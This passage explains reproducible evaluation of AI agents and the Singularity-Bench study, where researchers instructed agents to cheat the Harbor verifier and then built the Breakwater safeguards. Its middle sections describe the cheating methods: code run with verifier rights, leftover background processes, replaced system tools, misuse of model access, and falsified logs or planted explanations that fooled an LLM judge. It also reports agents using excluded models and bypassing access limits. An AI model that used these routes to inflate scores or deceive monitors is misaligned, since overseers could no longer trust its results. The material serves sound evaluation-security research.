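PaperBench does the equivalent of a clean rebuild for the experiments. It does not require two runs to produce identical files, and its scores are not fully repeatable because the grader's answers can vary. Experimental results may vary too, so the instructions allow a reasonable margin of error when comparing them with the paper's.

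The clean run also needs to be separate from the agent's environment. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* describes a work-in-progress version for the Inspect evaluation software that runs the script and grades the results in a separate task with a fresh sandbox. Another copy of the Inspect Evals page lists reproduction in the agent's own sandbox as a difference from the original, so users should check which procedure their version follows. The current version also omits the original's access to the host machine's Docker service, which could let an agent leave its sandbox.

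### Dependencies and the network

The example script in PaperBench's instructions installs Python from the network without specifying a version, then runs a program that counts the letter "r" in "strawberry". A later run might therefore install a different version. This would hardly affect the count, but it could change the result of a machine-learning experiment.

Code can depend on packages it doesn't name, and their versions may need to be specified too. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, give the example of a Python project that lists only `pandas`, a data-analysis library. The installer also adds `numpy` and four other packages that `pandas` needs. Fixing only the version of `pandas` could let the other five change, so a complete record must list all six. Vangala and Malik also found that different coding agents often listed different packages for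 the same task, with agreement as low as 7 percent.

Missing dependencies cause many failures in clean environments. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tested 300 projects from three coding agents, using only the dependencies the agents had specified. Of these projects, 68.3 percent ran without changes. The rate was 89.2 percent for Python projects and 44.0 percent for Java projects.

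The evaluator must also decide whether to allow network access. PaperBench's scripts may need it to download packages and data, and according to the instructions, API keys will be available during the run. But an unchanged submission can fail if a remote file changes or disappears.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of 93 tasks from several sciences, turns the network off. It deletes earlier results, restores only the submitted package in a refreshed container and scores only the files that the new run generates. The run cannot access the private grading materials. Turning the network off removes the uncertainty of downloads, but everything the script needs must already be in the container or the submission, so the installation command in the strawberry example would fail.

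PaperBenchX also runs its own solution to each task from a clean copy of the environment. This can reveal a task that depends on an undeclared file before an agent loses points because of it. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard for automatically generated security tasks. Each task must pass a rebuild and regrading in a clean Linux container, and the reference solution must score exactly 100 every time.

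### Random seeds and hardware

Repeated runs can differ even when every package is the same. An experiment that uses random numbers may need a fixed seed, and the seed must control every source of randomness that matters. For example, MetaShare's choice between patches could change when Python restarted.

PaperBench's published scores also vary because the agent writes a new submission on each attempt. On one paper, three attempts by the same o1 agent scored 44.8, 22.9 and 9.8 percent. These scores do not measure how repeatable the grading is. To measure that, the evaluator would have to run and grade the same submission several times. Starace and colleagues recommend several attempts per paper because a single attempt gives a poor estimate of an agent's ability.

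Hardware can also change results by affecting rounding. PaperBench uses the same GPU model for every clean run, including the runs for four human attempts that were originally made on a faster model. This makes comparisons fairer but does not show that the results would hold on other hardware.

Running time is particularly sensitive to the machine. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reference solutions from software-speed benchmarks met the benchmarks' own validity rules on only some machines. OPAL therefore uses Lean's own count of the work Lean does instead of seconds.

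### The cost of rebuilding

A full build and measurement of an OPAL project takes 10 to 20 minutes. That is reasonable after an agent has worked for several hours, but a search with 1,000 candidates would need about 170 to 330 hours of machine time. OPAL also gives agents a tool that measures only the length of the code and takes seconds, so they can use it while editing and leave the full measurement for later.

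Rerunning an experiment can take as long as creating it. One PaperBenchX task, on light passing through a grating, gives the agent seven hours and allows six for the clean run and grading. At PaperBench's 12-hour limit, running one submission for each of the 20 papers could take 240 hours on one GPU, although at the observed average run time it would take less than two hours in total.

A large search could save compute by rebuilding only the candidates that might replace the current best, but a candidate with a false score could then become a parent before its clean rebuild. Rebuilding every candidate before it can become a parent would prevent this. Reusing compiled copies of unchanged dependencies could reduce the compute those rebuilds need, provided that candidates can read the shared cache but not write to it.

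## Singularity-Bench: protecting tests, credentials and scores while submitted code runs

A clean rebuild, as in OPAL and PaperBench, removes what an agent leaves behind, but the submitted code can still interfere with the evaluation while it runs. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues study this problem in the benchmark *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (November 2026). They instructed agents to cheat and found that a widely used evaluation framework gave the submissions higher scores than they deserved. They then added five safeguards, which caught every attack they list.

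### Six tasks, four of which require running submitted code

Singularity-Bench tests whether agents can build the systems developers use to create AI agents. In each task, an agent starts with a small amount of code and has no internet access except to reach its own language model. The evaluator compares the result with a human-built system on the same hardware.

| Task | What the agent builds | Time limit | Does the evaluator run submitted code? |
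|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A language model trained from scratch | 12 hours | Yes |
| Mid-training | A language model prepared for a fixed round of further training | 12 hours | No |
| Post-training | A coding model improved through trial and error | 12 hours | No |
| Inference | A server that runs a large language model | 12 hours | Yes |
| Agent harness | A harness for coding agents | 6 hours | Yes |
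| Cluster management | Software that shares 16 graphics processors among 28 models | 4 hours | Yes |

An agent's overall score is its average result relative to the human-built systems, so a score of 1 means it did as well as they did. Claude Opus 5.5, in the Claude Code harness, scored 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60.

The harness task most closely resembles the searches in Meta-Harness and Harmony Harness. The agent may use only Python's standard library. The evaluator then runs the finished harness on three GPU kernel-writing tasks and two bug-fixing tasks, each with three language models, for 15 runs in total.

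The evaluator has to run a harness to score it, and during scoring the harness may be able to reach the test answers, the access keys and the file that holds the score. A harness that exploits this access can still compile, have the right interface and pass a smoke test. Some of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels got past their correctness check through a weakness of this kind.

In the mid-training and post-training tasks, the agent submits only the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so no submitted code has to run. In the mid-training task, for example, trusted code checks that the weights have the right names and shapes and contain only finite numbers, then loads them into its own software. This is safer than running submitted code, but it works only when the submission can be pure data. Attacks still succeeded on both tasks because the agent could affect other things that the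 scoring depended on.

### How Harbor separates the agent from the verifier

Zhou and colleagues tested a framework called Harbor. Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced it as a rebuilt version of its own evaluation software, and Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* draws on 54 benchmarks adapted to run in it. In version 0.15.0, according to Zhou and colleagues, the agent works in one container as an ordinary user. When the agent finishes, a second container runs the verifier, the part of the evaluator that checks the submission and calculates the score. The verifier has administrator rights, and the agent cannot change it directly.

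According to Harbor's *convert-separate-verifier*, a set of instructions for changing a task's settings, the verifier by default runs in the agent's container after the agent has finished. A task can instead give the verifier a fresh container, where it can access only the files that the task has declared and any supporting services that are still running. Harbor calls this an additional security boundary. However, the verifier cannot inspect anything that the task did not save to a declared location, so a sound submission could fail if the task's author forgets a file.

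The difference affects how far the test results apply. Some of the attacks relied on programs that kept running after the agent's session ended. A separate verifier receives copied files but no running programs, so it might have stopped these attacks without other safeguards.

Harbor can also limit network access and credentials. Harbor's *Network Policy* lets a task set different network rules for the verification phase, so an agent could call its language model while working, but its submission could not during scoring. Blocking those calls would not suit the harness task, because a harness cannot work without a language model.

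By default, Harbor's hosted service gives the agent substitute credentials for five major model providers and keeps the real keys outside the container, so the agent can't copy them from there. Other secrets selected for the agent enter the container unchanged. A substitute credential that still works during scoring could also give the submission help it should not have, so credentials for the agent's session should expire before the evaluator runs the submission.

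### Four kinds of failure

Zhou and colleagues found four main ways in which plain Harbor failed to protect the evaluation:

- Submitted code ran with the verifier's rights, so it could reach things that the agent itself could not.
- Programs that the agent had started kept running in the background and interfered with the scoring.
- The agent replaced standard software that the verifier later used.
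- The agent used its permitted connection to a model provider to get forbidden help, such as extra training text from another model.

Agents can misuse a model connection without being told to cheat. In an informal run of an earlier version of the harness task, an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested its harness on models that the rules excluded. This is less serious than changing a score, but it could give the agent an advantage over agents that followed the rules.

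Undetected cheating can also do lasting harm when developers train agents on such tasks. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent could learn malicious behaviour, because training would reward whatever raised the score.

### Deliberately hostile submissions

To find weaknesses, the researchers had three language models read the benchmark's code and propose ways to gain an unfair advantage. They turned each proposal into instructions, which a fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, followed in the full evaluation. An attack counted as successful if the submission received a higher score than it deserved.

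The researchers found that their attacks covered nine of the ten security risks for AI agents listed by OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance. The remaining risk concerns communication between agents, which does not occur in this benchmark.

Singularity-Bench tested plain Harbor and a version with a language-model judge that inspected every file the agent produced and followed a checklist. It then ran the listed attacks against Breakwater, its extended version of Harbor.

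| Evaluation system | Attacks listed | Succeeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Harbor | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Harbor with a judge | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Breakwater | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The lists are selections from a larger collection, and Zhou and colleagues do not report its size or how many attacks failed. The zeros for Harbor therefore do not mean that it stops nothing. The results show that every task had at least one serious weakness, but they do not include a success rate. Half of the 22 attacks on plain Harbor targeted the pre-training task, and each of the other tasks had two or three.

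The judge failed for three reasons. In some cases the agent could alter its own logs, so the judge read a false history. In others, submitted code reached the verifier and changed the judge's instructions or bypassed the judge. The judge also accepted an innocent explanation that the agent had left among its files, which required no tampering.

Protecting the logs and isolating the judge would address the first two weaknesses, but a judge can still accept a false explanation in an accurate log. JAMS reduces this risk by withholding the coding agent's reasoning from the judge. A judge could also check every explanation against other evidence, but some explanations, such as a temporary hardware fault that left no trace, can't be checked this way.

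All six attacks on the judge combined cheating to raise the score with an attempt to mislead the judge. The test therefore does not measure how often the judge would catch the same cheating without that attempt.

### Breakwater's five safeguards

Breakwater starts by recording fingerprints of the installed programs, like the hashes used to compare builds. It checks the programs again after the agent's session and automatically fails the submission if any fingerprint differs. This protects the tools the evaluation relies on. The check would miss harmful code in the submission itself, or a change to a program with no recorded fingerprint.

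The fingerprint check could also reject an agent that repaired a tool for a good reason. In the pre-training task, the supplied compiler did not support the benchmark's graphics processors. Five agents adapted it and all five received scores, so either they made the changes in their own files or the fingerprints do not cover the compiler.

The second safeguard is a router for model calls. Plain Harbor allows traffic to the provider's address, which many models may share. Breakwater's router handles each call and blocks those to models the agent may not use. It cannot enforce rules about what the agent uses a permitted model for. In the pre-training task, for example, an agent may ask its model for help with the training code but not for text to train on. Both requests could go to the same permitted model, so someone would have to review their content to tell them apart.

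Other developers have restricted network access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude worked around access restrictions. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations that October, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

When the agent's session ends, Breakwater stops all running programs. This protects the score file and any test answers that become available only during scoring. Breakwater does not delete the agent's files, so harmful code in the submission can start again when the evaluator runs it. Honest agents also need to save their models before the shutdown, or they will lose the work from any training run still in progress.

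Breakwater also keeps an external log of the agent's actions and any reasoning the agent's harness outputs. The agent cannot read or change this log, so it cannot erase evidence before the judge sees it. The log may still be incomplete. It might record that an agent ran `train.py` but not everything the program did, and it cannot include reasoning the harness never outputs.

The last safeguard is a restricted phase between the agent's session and verification. Breakwater runs the submitted code with limited permissions in a copy of the agent's environment, separate from the verifier and the judge. This protects the answers, the scoring code and the judge's instructions from the submitted code, which would otherwise run beside them.

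This phase reuses the agent's environment rather than rebuilding it cleanly, so a submission may depend on files left over from development. But keeping compiled files can help an honest submission. For example, the inference server written by Opus 5.5 came with precompiled code to avoid compiling while answering requests.

Isolation also cannot enforce every rule of a task. The pre-training score measures how well a model predicts each word in a text from the words before it, but the submitted program receives a whole block of text at once. A container cannot check whether the program uses later words to predict earlier ones, so the evaluator must make sure that it does not.

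Singularity-Bench therefore also asks the model to write the final words of 500 private passages. A submission needs only one correct answer, or 0.2 percent, to pass this test. A judge also checks whether the two results are plausible together.

### The bug-repair harness in a restricted phase

Suppose the evaluator uses a design like Breakwater's to score the bug-repair harness on fifty bugs. The restricted container holds the bug reports and the projects but not the hidden tests. The evaluator calls `solve` on each report, and the harness reaches its language model through a router. The evaluator then closes the container and keeps only the fifty patches.

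The harness returns patches, which are code, and the hidden tests have to run the patched project. This brings submitted code and tests together again, even though the harness never had access to the tests. If the harness returned numbers instead, the verifier could compare them with the stored answers and never run submitted code.

The evaluator could test each patch in another disposable container, with no credentials and no access to the other tests or the score file. A patch could then interfere only with its own test. The verifier should calculate the final score outside that container, but it still needs the test's pass or fail result from inside, which the patched code might affect.

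Where possible, the container should return the patched program's output, and the verifier should compare it with an answer that was never in the container. Many software tests instead call functions inside the program and inspect the results directly, so separating the tests from the program would require rewriting them.

The same difficulty arises in Singularity-Bench, because two of the five tasks for submitted harnesses are bug repairs. The three kernel tasks are easier to separate in principle, because a kernel outputs an array of numbers that trusted code can compare elsewhere. The evaluator still has to measure the running time where the kernel runs.

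### Evidence from attacks designed by the defenders

Breakwater caught all 28 listed attacks, but Zhou and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence. They built the safeguards to fix the weaknesses that the attacks had revealed, so the result mainly confirms that the fixes work. It is weaker evidence that Breakwater would catch attacks nobody had thought of.

The 28 attacks were not a random sample of everything a hostile agent might try. Even if they had been, Breakwater could miss about 10 percent of attacks at the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The list also contains fewer than 28 independent ideas, because two of the attacks extend attacks on plain Harbor by adding a cover-up.

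The researchers do not report a second round in which attackers tried to defeat Breakwater after studying it. Attacks by an outside team that knew the design would be a harder test, especially if the team reported every attempt. The same model carried out all the attacks, so a more capable one might succeed with plans that failed here.

The paper does not identify which safeguard stopped each attack, and it includes no tests with individual safeguards removed. Some safeguards may overlap. For example, running the verifier in a fresh container might make it unnecessary to stop leftover programs, as long as the agent's old container could no longer reach anything used in scoring.

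Some of the protection should still work against new attacks. Stopping all leftover programs does not require recognising what any of them does, and an external log protects the record against many kinds of tampering. The judge is less certain to work against new attacks because it has to recognise each deception.

### Failures among ordinary submissions

The main experiment had 66 submissions, one from each of 11 agents on each of six tasks. Eight failed or were refused a score, six of them on the inference task, one on pre-training and one on the harness task. The causes were ordinary in all eight cases. In the pre-training case, a badly formed command ended the agent's session after 53 minutes, before the agent had saved a model. In the harness case, the session ended with only the starter code in place.

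The six inference servers crashed, ran out of memory, timed out or gave too many wrong answers. The evaluator measures how much a server would earn by answering requests, but the server must also reach at least 95 percent of the reference model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, which made the pass mark about 88.2 percent. One server would have earned $2.70 per GPU-hour, but it answered only 74.0 percent of the problems correctly and scored zero.

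Another server failed because it kept working on requests that users had abandoned. All 560 requests in the accuracy test that followed timed out while waiting behind the old ones. The server might have answered correctly in a separate test, but scoring it zero is reasonable here because the task was to build a working service, which needs to drop abandoned requests.

The judge wrongly failed at least one submission, a pre-training entry from GLM 5.3 working in the Codex harness, because of a fault in the code that generated text. A manual review found that the fault was an unintentional bug that did not affect the main measurement, and the researchers restored the score. Without the review, the agent's overall score would have fallen from 0.373 to about 0.228. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many other submissions the judge flagged, so the judge's false-rejection rate is unknown.

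Two submitted harnesses with ordinary faults also passed the scripted smoke tests, but later sent messages that model providers refused. One corrupted its record of earlier tool calls when it shortened a long conversation, which caused failures in 7 of its 15 runs. The other omitted a tool's name that one provider required, which ended four runs. Harmony Harness's self-test, which checks providers' message formats, might catch the missing name. To catch the other fault, a scripted conversation would have to be long enough for the harness to shorten it.

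A third harness, written by GPT-6.1 Sol, had its own completion check, which was too weak. If the agent had changed any files, it had to run a test command before the harness would accept the work as finished, but the harness did not check whether the test had passed. In three of its five runs with MiniMax M3 as the language model, the harness accepted a claim of success for work that scored zero.
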